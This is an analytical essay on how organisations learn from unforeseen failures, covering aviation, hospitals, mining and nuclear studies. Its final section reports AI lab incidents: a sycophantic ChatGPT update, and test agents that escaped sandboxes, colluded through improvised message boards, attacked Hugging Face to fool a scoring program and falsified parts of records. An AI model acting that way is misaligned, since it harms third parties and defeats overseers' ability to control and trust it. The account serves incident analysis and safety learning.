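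In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled stalls, sudden changes of wind and engine failures well when these occurred as they had practised, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same problems appeared unexpectedly. In a 2018 experiment with 20 pilots, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave one group varied and unpredictable control problems and the other similar problems in a predictable order. The first group coped better with a surprise at the end. Both studies were small, and even a surprised pilot in a simulator expects some kind of trouble. The results still support training crews with unannounced combinations of faults that they have not seen before.

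Crews need to practise sharing what they know as well as their technical skills. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the low fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's plan. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and airlines began to teach what became known as crew resource management. Captains learn to ask for information and share out the work, and junior crew learn to state a concern clearly and repeat it if the captain does not respond. The captain still has the final say but should let whoever knows most about a problem take the lead on it, as officers did on the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied.

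### United 232

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a large fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes how the debris and the break-up of the engine disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer a DC-10. The closest failure they had trained for was the loss of two systems.

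This failure could have been foreseen, because a Japan Airlines 747 had lost all its hydraulics in 1985 and crashed, killing 520 people. But the manufacturer, the FAA and United had judged the total loss of hydraulic control on a DC-10 too remote to need a procedure. United's head of operations called it "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. The crew therefore had no procedure to follow, just as if the failure had been unforeseeable.

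When the plane began rolling to the right, the captain, Al Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, which brought the wings back towards level. From then on the crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United pilot who trained and tested DC-10 crews, was on board and offered to help. Haynes invited him into the cockpit at once, sent him back to look at the wings, and then gave him the throttles so that the other pilots could work the flight controls.

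Fitch needed a hand on each throttle because the damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right. Its nose also rose and fell about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so he had to correct movements before they became obvious. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown and the plane broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died, including one passenger who died a month later.

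The NTSB asked experienced DC-10 pilots to attempt the same landing in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was almost impossible. Investigators concluded that crews could not be taught to land such an aircraft safely. Practice in working together had helped the crew on the actual flight, and the Board saw their cooperation as a sign that the training United had given for about ten years was valuable.

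It is impossible to tell from one flight how much credit the training deserves. The three members of the original crew estimated they had about 65,000 hours of flying experience between them, and they were lucky to have Fitch on board. But Haynes still had to accept his help, and a captain who thought asking for advice looked weak might have left him in his seat. The FAA later ordered changes to the DC-10's hydraulic system because it could not rely on other crews to repeat the achievement.

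### Calling for help without a diagnosis

Unlike a pilot in mid-air, a worker on the ground can often stop. The right to stop work is useful in a strange situation because workers need only a reasonable concern to use it, even if they can't explain what is wrong. The radiation staff at Diablo Canyon had such a right.

Hospitals apply the same idea through rapid-response teams, which bring intensive-care skills to an ordinary ward. A nurse can call the team when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit or, in many hospitals, because of serious worry about the patient alone. Like the reactor guidelines, this lets treatment begin before anyone has made a diagnosis. The nurse also doesn't have to persuade a senior doctor first.

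The largest randomised trial of such teams, the MERIT study, found no clear benefit. Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or continue as before, and published the results in 2005. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without them, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

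The teams may have had too little opportunity to help. Staff had called them for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The other hospitals also improved during the study, which made any benefit harder to detect. A smaller English trial, published in 2004, introduced a similar service to the wards of one hospital in random order and did find fewer deaths. The benefit therefore remains uncertain, and the Australian result suggests that creating a team does little unless staff notice the signs and feel able to call.

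Simulation has produced a clearer result on the easier problem of handling known types of crisis. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding. The teams missed 6% of the important steps when they had crisis checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. Every crisis had a written procedure, so the trial is better evidence of how well teams remember a procedure under stress than of how they cope without one.

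### Learning from work that goes well

David Woods and the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering, a field that studies how people keep complicated systems working when conditions change. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel argues that organisations learn too much from accidents and too little from ordinary success. If an activity goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes, in which people may have noticed a problem and adjusted.

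This matters for unanticipated failures because the adjustments reveal abilities that aren't in any procedure, as when staff improvised with mass-casualty armbands during the hospital's computer failure. A manager who knows about these abilities can protect the staff and supplies that make them possible, which someone who knew only the official procedures might cut.

Hollnagel looks for four abilities in an organisation: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. He has proposed questionnaires for assessing them, but the questions differ between organisations and respondents assess themselves. An auditor can check whether a pump starts much more easily than whether a team would improvise well in a situation nobody can specify. People may also be tempted to infer from an accident that the team lacked resilience.

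Nancy Leveson also disputed Hollnagel's starting point in 2020, arguing that his picture of traditional safety work is a caricature because safety engineers have long analysed how a system is supposed to work as well as how it has failed. Admiring everyday adjustments can also be dangerous, because people cannot tell from success alone whether an adjustment is sound or is dangerous and has been lucky. The controllers' adjustments at Washington's airport succeeded for years before the collision.

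An organisation could test whether studying and practising their own adjustments helps teams handle surprises. It could give only some teams this extra preparation, then set all its teams the same surprise exercise. Assessors who did not know which teams had the extra preparation could measure how quickly each regained control. The results would not prove that a team could handle every surprise, but they would be better evidence than a questionnaire.

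### What recovery costs and where it fails

Spare people and equipment look wasteful while nothing goes wrong. An early estimate put the cost of FLEX at up to $2 million per reactor, which is less than each of Diablo Canyon's reactors once earned in a day. The continuing work is harder to protect from cuts. Someone has to start the pumps regularly, replace old hoses and train new staff to connect them, but a manager looking for savings can cut any of these tasks with no immediate effect. Unannounced drills help reveal this neglect, especially if the organisers occasionally remove a key person or declare the first-choice equipment broken.

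Recovery also requires something left to recover and enough time to recover it. Once the joint in Challenger's booster had failed, the crew had no way to escape, and greater skill could not have saved them. When *r* is close to zero, an organisation has to prevent the failure or decide not to run the operation.

An organisation can sometimes arrange for the first failure to happen on a smaller scale. Low power helped the reactor at Davis-Besse survive its stuck valve, and operators normally raise a new reactor's power in stages, with tests at each one. Starting small gives people a chance to discover a mistaken belief while the damage is still limited. It offers less protection against dangers that grow with age, such as the cracks in the Aloha Airlines 737.

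## How well organisations learn from failure: the measured evidence

The history of a single accident can show how an organisation missed a warning or used one well, but not how often organisations learn from failure. To measure this, researchers count failures at many organisations over many years and check whether those that have failed do better afterwards. The best-known counts cover rocket launches, airline accidents and deaths in coal mines. All three seem to show learning, although a later critique showed that a common statistical method can produce the same result from random numbers.

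### Rockets, airlines and coal mines

Rocket launches suit this research because they fail fairly often and a failure is easy to tell from a success. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied launches by governments and companies. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. A year later, they also retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

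At those rates, about 56% (0.89⁵) of the lesson from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1% of the lesson from a success. Madsen and Desai estimated the rates by giving older events less weight in their model and finding how quickly that weight should shrink; they did not test what engineers remembered. They also found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures, which fits the experiments in which people judged near misses almost as favourably as successes.

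Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, investigated which failures teach the most. They took 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and faulty maintenance. They then measured how varied the causes were:

diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance mistake scores 1.10.

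Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years went on to have fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. One airline executive described how this might work. A pilot at his airline had taken off without de-icing, and within a year mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked more deeply and realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had rushed because of its emphasis on leaving on time.

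Repeated accidents with the same cause helped airlines improve only when each accident had a single cause. The largest airlines showed no measurable benefit from variety in the causes of their own accidents, but they improved as the whole industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that this improvement could reflect better technology, tighter regulation or lessons from other airlines, because their measure of industry experience combines all three. Variety is also hard to separate from the number of accidents, since an airline with more accidents will usually have more kinds of cause. The two had a correlation of 0.82, although the statistical model controlled for the number of accidents.

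*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009), the coal-mining study, analysed 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 American mines between 1983 and 2006, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7% for one year only. Each fatal accident also lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%.

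Madsen estimated that a given mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years, even if nobody had learned anything. Some mines are much riskier than others, so the real number was probably higher, but the 85% figure still depends on rather few repeat accidents.

The small effect on other mines may matter more than the large effect at the mine that had the accident. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. Reducing the risk at one average mine by 85% would prevent about one accident in 300 years. If the estimates are right, spreading a lesson across the industry prevents far more accidents than keeping it at the mine where the accident happened.

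Madsen could not tell from his data why the mines became safer. He linked the fading of the improvement to staff turnover of 37% a year, which would leave about 10% of the original workforce after five years. But inspectors also tend to watch a mine closely after a death, and their attention may fade over the same period. Tighter regulation is probably why the benefit to other mines grew in the third and fourth years.

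### A model that finds learning in random numbers

Many studies of learning from failure use some version of this model:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × earlier successes + *c* × earlier failures + other factors

If *c* is negative, each earlier failure is associated with a lower chance of failing again, and researchers usually interpret this as learning. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the model on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In one example, the estimated effect of each earlier failure was to reduce the chance of another by three percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and false results were statistically significant far more often than the usual test should allow.

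The error comes from the way the counts of past successes and failures grow. After its second failure, an organisation has a run of successes that ends with its third failure. Among the attempts made with exactly two past failures, the one that fails therefore always has the most past successes, so successes appear to raise the risk of failure. But the real risk stays level as successes accumulate, and the model can fit this level risk only if past failures appear to lower it. The significance test is also unreliable because both counts keep growing instead of varying around a stable average.

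Bennett and Snyder then used the records of American liver transplants. With the standard model, they found strong evidence that transplant centres had learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but they found about twice as much learning when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They recommend counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. With this method, they found no direct evidence of learning. A death within a day of one transplant was associated with a slightly higher risk for the next patient, perhaps because the centre was having a bad period. The method covered at most the ten previous operations, so it could easily miss an improvement that took a year of retraining.

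Bennett and Snyder list the launch and airline studies among those with similar models, but they did not re-analyse either and say that such studies may have features that reduce the problem. The launch study looks more vulnerable because it used total successes and total failures together. The airline study looked back only three years and its main finding was about the variety of causes, so the criticism mostly affects its more general claim that airlines with more past accidents had fewer later ones.

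In 2026 Bennett and Snyder's paper won an award from the journal that published it. The judges went further than the paper, claiming that without a correction, these large samples are less informative than close observation of organisations (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Researchers who observed organisations closely have mostly found little learning. Tucker and Edmondson, for example, watched nurses work around the same problems without reporting them.

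Even with a better formula, improvement could have causes other than learning from failure. Rockets improve because suppliers make better engines, and this happens over the same years that the count of past failures rises. Organisations that give up also drop out of the record, and a mine that closes after a fatal accident cannot have another. SpaceX's first three launches failed between 2006 and 2008, and the company had almost run out of money when the fourth succeeded. If that one had failed too, SpaceX would probably have closed, and its later successes would not be in the data. A researcher who compares long-lived organisations may therefore be measuring which ones had enough money to survive several failures.

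The results also differ between industries. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* reports that biotechnology companies learned more from success than from failure, and that only late-stage failures helped. Related failures at other companies were associated with a higher chance of failure, the opposite of the finding in coal mining. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, point out that the evidence of learning comes mostly from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Unanticipated failures are also rare, but their causes are usually unclear at first.

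### Industries that became safer

Long safety records of whole industries are another possible source of evidence. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members analyse accidents, estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and check whether airlines adopt the best ones. The team itself reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

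Some of the credit probably belongs to the team, but accident rates were falling long before it existed. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures for 11 large US airlines in the late 1950s and the early 1980s, and all 11 had improved. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8. Jets had replaced propeller aircraft, and pilots had gained better navigation equipment and simulators. During the safety team's first decade, the FAA also required airliners to carry improved equipment that warns pilots about high ground. The team had supported this measure, so the effects of its work and of the new technology are hard to separate even in principle. Comparing airlines that adopted a remedy early with similar ones that adopted it late would help, but a federal rule usually applies to all of them at about the same time.

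From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The collision at Washington ended this run. Thousands of close encounters there were already on file, but they had not affected the accident figures.

Nuclear power has a similar record. In its reports up to the early 2020s, the NRC had found no significant precursor since Davis-Besse in 2002, and precursors in general had become less common. INPO's exchange of lessons may have contributed to this, but so may stricter rules after Three Mile Island, better equipment and the closure of some older reactors. The count can also fall without plants having fewer faults. If a plant adds a backup generator, analysts will calculate a lower chance of core damage from the same fault, so an identical event may no longer count as a precursor. That fall partly reflects a real gain in safety.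 The count also leaves out accident paths missing from the analysts' models, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse was until 2002.

### Hospitals count different harms

Studies disagree about whether American hospitals have become safer. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2010) reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina between 2002 and 2007. They found about 25 instances of harm per 100 admissions and no clear improvement over the six years. The inspector general of the US health department found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018.

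Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found more encouraging results in the records of about 245,000 patients from 2010 to 2019. Among heart attack patients, for example, harmful events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays.

Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. Eldridge and colleagues tracked 21 specified kinds of harm, such as falls and certain infections, while the other reviewers searched patients' records for harm of almost any kind. Hospitals may well have reduced the harms that national safety programmes measure while making little progress on the rest. The studies also covered different hospitals, patients and years, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. If it is right, hospitals have become better at preventing harms that were already listed, but that is weak evidence that they can deal with new ones.

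Some hospitals have adopted full high-reliability programmes that combine staff training, daily safety meetings and closer analysis of errors. Stephen Muething and colleagues (2012) reported that serious safety events at Cincinnati Children's Hospital fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days during such a programme. In a 2019 evidence review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Stephanie Veazie and colleagues found promising results from programmes that combined several measures, but there were few evaluations, and most of them compared a hospital with its own past.

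Comparing a hospital's results before and after it starts a programme can be badly misleading. A hospital that starts a programme after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. Its own staff often decide which events count as serious, and their standards can change. Other hospitals may be improving at the same rate without the programme.

Matching Michigan, an English project to reduce bloodstream infections from the tubes that intensive-care units place in large veins, shows how large this last effect can be. Units joined in groups at different times, and infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days of use. The groups that joined later already had lower rates before their training began, and the decline did not speed up afterwards. Julian Bion and colleagues, who published the results in 2013, concluded that much of the improvement, which a simple comparison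 would have credited to the project, was part of a wider trend.

Karlene Roberts told Luce in 2019 that she saw "minimal success" in healthcare, while her colleague Rangaraj Ramanujam thought the situation was becoming much more encouraging. No trial has yet settled this by randomly assigning hospitals to a complete high-reliability programme.

### Perrow's challenge

Charles Perrow would have expected some accidents to continue however well people learned. Roberto (2008) explains in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* that Perrow classified dangerous systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one change quickly causes others, because the steps must happen in a fixed order and there is little spare time or material. A factory assembly line may be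 tightly coupled, but its operators can see which machine has stopped. In a nuclear plant, several small failures may interact before anyone understands them, and there may be no time to find out. Perrow thought that "normal accidents" were inevitable in systems with both properties, though not necessarily frequent.

The usual remedies for complexity and tight coupling can conflict. Complexity requires people close to the work to investigate and improvise, whereas tight coupling requires strict central control, because an improvised step in one place can cause trouble elsewhere. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. The Berkeley researchers thought that aircraft carriers managed it by shifting authority as the pace of work changed.

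Researchers have also found Perrow's categories hard to apply. Roberto cites Marais, Dulac and Leveson, who argue that engineers deliberately made American air traffic control loosely coupled so that a problem in one area of the sky would not spread to the next. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, could not tell which category the operation belonged to. He concluded that a system can be loosely coupled most of the time and suddenly become tightly coupled. If so, managers can reduce coupling, for example by adding time between steps, and accidents are less inevitable than Perrow thought.

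In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools of thought against the history of American nuclear weapons. The military seemed a good case for high reliability because it had generous funding, constant training and several layers of protection, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found many more close calls than outsiders had known about, and some resembled Perrow's accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba just as a real satellite appeared over the horizon.

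In another case, a safeguard created a new danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the base meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the crash had destroyed the radar station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

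Sagan argued that the military learned slowly from such events because people had reasons to hide them or interpret them favourably. Commanders wanted to protect their reputations, investigators blamed junior operators, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. Haunschild and Sullivan cite his finding that some dangerous practices continued after the Cuban crisis exposed them. In November 1979, training data simulating a Soviet attack again appeared on live warning screens. Strong loyalty and discipline can help a crew work safely, but they may also discourage its members from admitting a mistake to outsiders.

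Sagan's evidence shows how learning can fail, but it is weaker support for the claim that an accident was inevitable. Each close call revealed a weakness, but each time somebody also recognised the false alarm in time. The same event can be read as evidence of danger or of safety, as March and his colleagues found with near collisions between aircraft.

### What counts as a high-reliability organisation

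Critics of the high-reliability school have mainly criticised how its researchers defined their cases and the fact that they started with organisations that already seemed reliable. Suppose that 100 organisations each have a 2% chance of disaster every year, whatever their habits. After 20 years, about 67 will have had no disaster. A researcher who visits only those 67 may find that they train hard and constantly talk about safety, but the other 33 might do the same.

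The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out that nobody agreed how few accidents an organisation must have to qualify as a high-reliability organisation. Roberts suggested counting how often an organisation could have failed disastrously but did not. Nancy Leveson and colleagues object that almost any organisation with dangerous technology would pass this test, because it has countless opportunities to fail. They also note that the researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can suspend flying if conditions become dangerous. Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A part can reliably do what its designers intended and still cause an accident, as the software on the 737 MAX did when it responded to a faulty sensor.

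Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, is an awkward case for the theory. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. Roberts told Luce that the company had not known exactly where its pipes were or what condition they were in. One part of a company can evidently run a reactor with great care while another neglects basic records. This supports the view that reliability is local, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can exclude whichever part of an organisation has failed. When asked why disasters continue, Roberts said that people do not do everything researchers recommend. She may be right, but she could give the same answer after any accident.

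Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove. It treats accidents as the unwanted but inevitable product of complex systems, a view that *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts with the high-reliability school's more hopeful one. If a complex plant runs for 50 years without a disaster, a supporter of Perrow can say that the disaster has not happened yet.

Todd La Porte replied in 1994 that critics had misread his Berkeley group, which had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had not promised that any organisation could avoid accidents forever. That describes the group's early papers accurately, but consultants later sold high reliability as a formula. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe moved further from the original label. They treat reliability as something people have to keep producing through their daily habits, so an organisation can lose it and an ordinary hospital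 ward can have some of it.

Their version is easier to test because researchers can measure the habits separately from the accidents, as Vogus and Sutcliffe did in their survey of nurses. It is also more modest, since better habits may reduce accidents in a complex system even if Perrow was right that they can never eliminate them.

### Has anyone measured learning from the unforeseen?

The best causal evidence comes from experiments on how people notice and respond to danger, such as those on near misses and unpredictable flight training. These experiments show that a method can change what people do in an exercise, but not that an organisation that adopts it will have fewer disasters.

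The evidence on reporting and investigation consists mainly of cases and comparisons without random assignment. Nobody has randomly assigned airlines to have legal protection for honest reports, or an independent investigator. Cases can still be convincing about a particular event. Tests on the 737's rudder valve revealed a previously unknown way for the rudder to reverse, and it does not take a controlled trial to see that replacing the valve removed that danger. The mining and airline studies provide some statistical evidence that lessons spread and fade, but regulation and better technology could explain much of it.

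None of the three large studies separated unforeseen failures from familiar ones. A researcher using the 23 categories of airline accident could have classed both flight 427's reversing rudder and a burst tyre as faulty equipment. Most deaths in coal mines come from dangers that miners have understood for generations, such as falling roofs and moving machinery. Risk may fall after a fatal accident mainly because people follow rules they already had. Madsen suggested that a death reminds miners to pay more attention to existing safety procedures.

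A direct study would be possible because organisations date their safety analyses. Reviewers who did not know how an organisation performed later could read what it had written before each accident and judge whether it included the mechanism that caused the harm. Researchers could then compare accident rates in the three years after foreseen and unforeseen failures. The main obstacle would be the small number of cases. If one in 20 of the events in the airline study had been unforeseen, there would have been about 67 such events, spread over 310 airlines and 15 years.

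## How AI labs have handled unforeseen failures

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs have had far less time than airlines or nuclear plants to learn from their failures, but some have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. An early example is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw it three days later.

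OpenAI's update had done well in automated tests before release, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI did not test for flattery when deciding whether to release a model, so it had only their vague impression to weigh against the good results, and it relied on the results. Before Challenger's launch, an engineer was similarly unable to quantify a concern about the cold, and could say only that it was "away from goodness".

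OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together caused the flattery. One rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. The company promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over worrying behaviour even if the numbers looked good. The last promise could help with problems that nobody has a test for, as long as people apply it beyond new releases of ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI's staff noticed something odd in unreleased models.

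### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

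OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed chronology. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm went off, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the same service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

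The agents crashed the service on 4 July by overloading it. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the weakness the agents had used, and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

The July responders treated the event as a software fault and quickly fixed it. The more important discovery was that agents meant to work separately were cooperating to get past the company's controls, and closing one weakness did not change that. The hospital that lost its computers had also found it harder to understand a mistaken belief than a broken part.

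OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the team in May had seen the agents' messages, and the June responders had identified the board. This is what Schulman calls an "unknown known", because the company had the information but it had not reached the people who needed it.

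The first two warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Agents often try strange things when they are stuck, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms led to nothing. The evidence on 5 July was much stronger, because agents had taken control of part of the company's own network and nobody had explained why. Keeping a test switched off for another week would have been a minor setback compared with an attack on another company, so even a small chance of such an attack justified waiting.

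### Nine days to identify the attacker

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, taking passwords and private code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI, where the agents were by then attacking the company's research systems. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of a break-in to its own systems. The two companies realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

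OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and one more day to announce it. Stealth does not explain the delay. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, with input from nearly 700 corporate security chiefs, found that the agents were clumsy as well as skilful. They repeated steps that had already worked and left references to their test throughout Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI could not see those logs, but its own servers held tens of thousands of messages in which the agents discussed what they were doing.

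Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and began blocking the test altogether the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the prototype and its close relatives, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still running.

### What OpenAI learned

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the rates for the two groups gives

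(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI had trained its agents to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Agents with nothing legitimate left to try looked for other ways to pass.

This finding is useful even if the next failure looks completely different, because a lab does not have to guess what a frustrated agent might do before it can remove impossible tasks or let agents report, without penalty, that they are stuck. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that cannot finish keeps working and so has longer to find the message board.

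OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may well have been rare, but the company's own evidence shows that its individual elements were not. Unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. OpenAI researchers also told outside investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. That history looks more like the repeated erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings than a chance combination of small faults.

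Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of this reasoning to all work in which a model uses tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because the run on 27 June continued when nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also specifying who can order a pause, because the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

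OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is a weak test, because its staff already knew about the incident when they improved the monitoring. The same limitation applied when Babcock & Wilcox tested reactor guidelines against the Three Mile Island accident.

A better test came on 20 September, when OpenAI's most advanced model at the time also got out of its sandbox. In *What Also Happened*, a blog post that strongly criticises the company's earlier conduct, Zvi says that OpenAI paused the model and has been responding much faster than it did before July. OpenAI has apparently improved more at responding to such failures than at preventing them.

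After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the prototype and delayed some of its largest training runs. It still released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, when Zvi's *AI #195* described early user feedback as unpromising. By early December, according to *AI #197*, OpenAI had also announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form.

### Six days inside OpenAI

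OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI, to examine the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part to help the others. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's summary also describes this interest in the scoring program but puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that has given up on finding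 a real solution and wants to fake one.

The agents also mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The first visit lasted only two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records, which led them to revise their report substantially. If they had published after the first visit, their account would have been much less reliable.

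Even this larger set covered only part of what happened. OpenAI set the period for the inquiry as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the strength of the safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies.

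The inquiry could therefore explain the agents' decisions much better than the staff's. It could not examine why the observations in May went no further, why the on-call staff let the run continue in June, or who decided in July that it was safe to restart. Leveson's method would have required an investigator to ask these questions, but OpenAI has kept them for its own review.

Each record was so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. About 7% of the records also contained small passages that agents had falsified as an experiment. The researchers found no larger falsification but acknowledge that a successful one would have been hard to detect.

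OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms of the inquiry and say whether it thought anything important was missing. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. But OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the version it received privately had more than 100.

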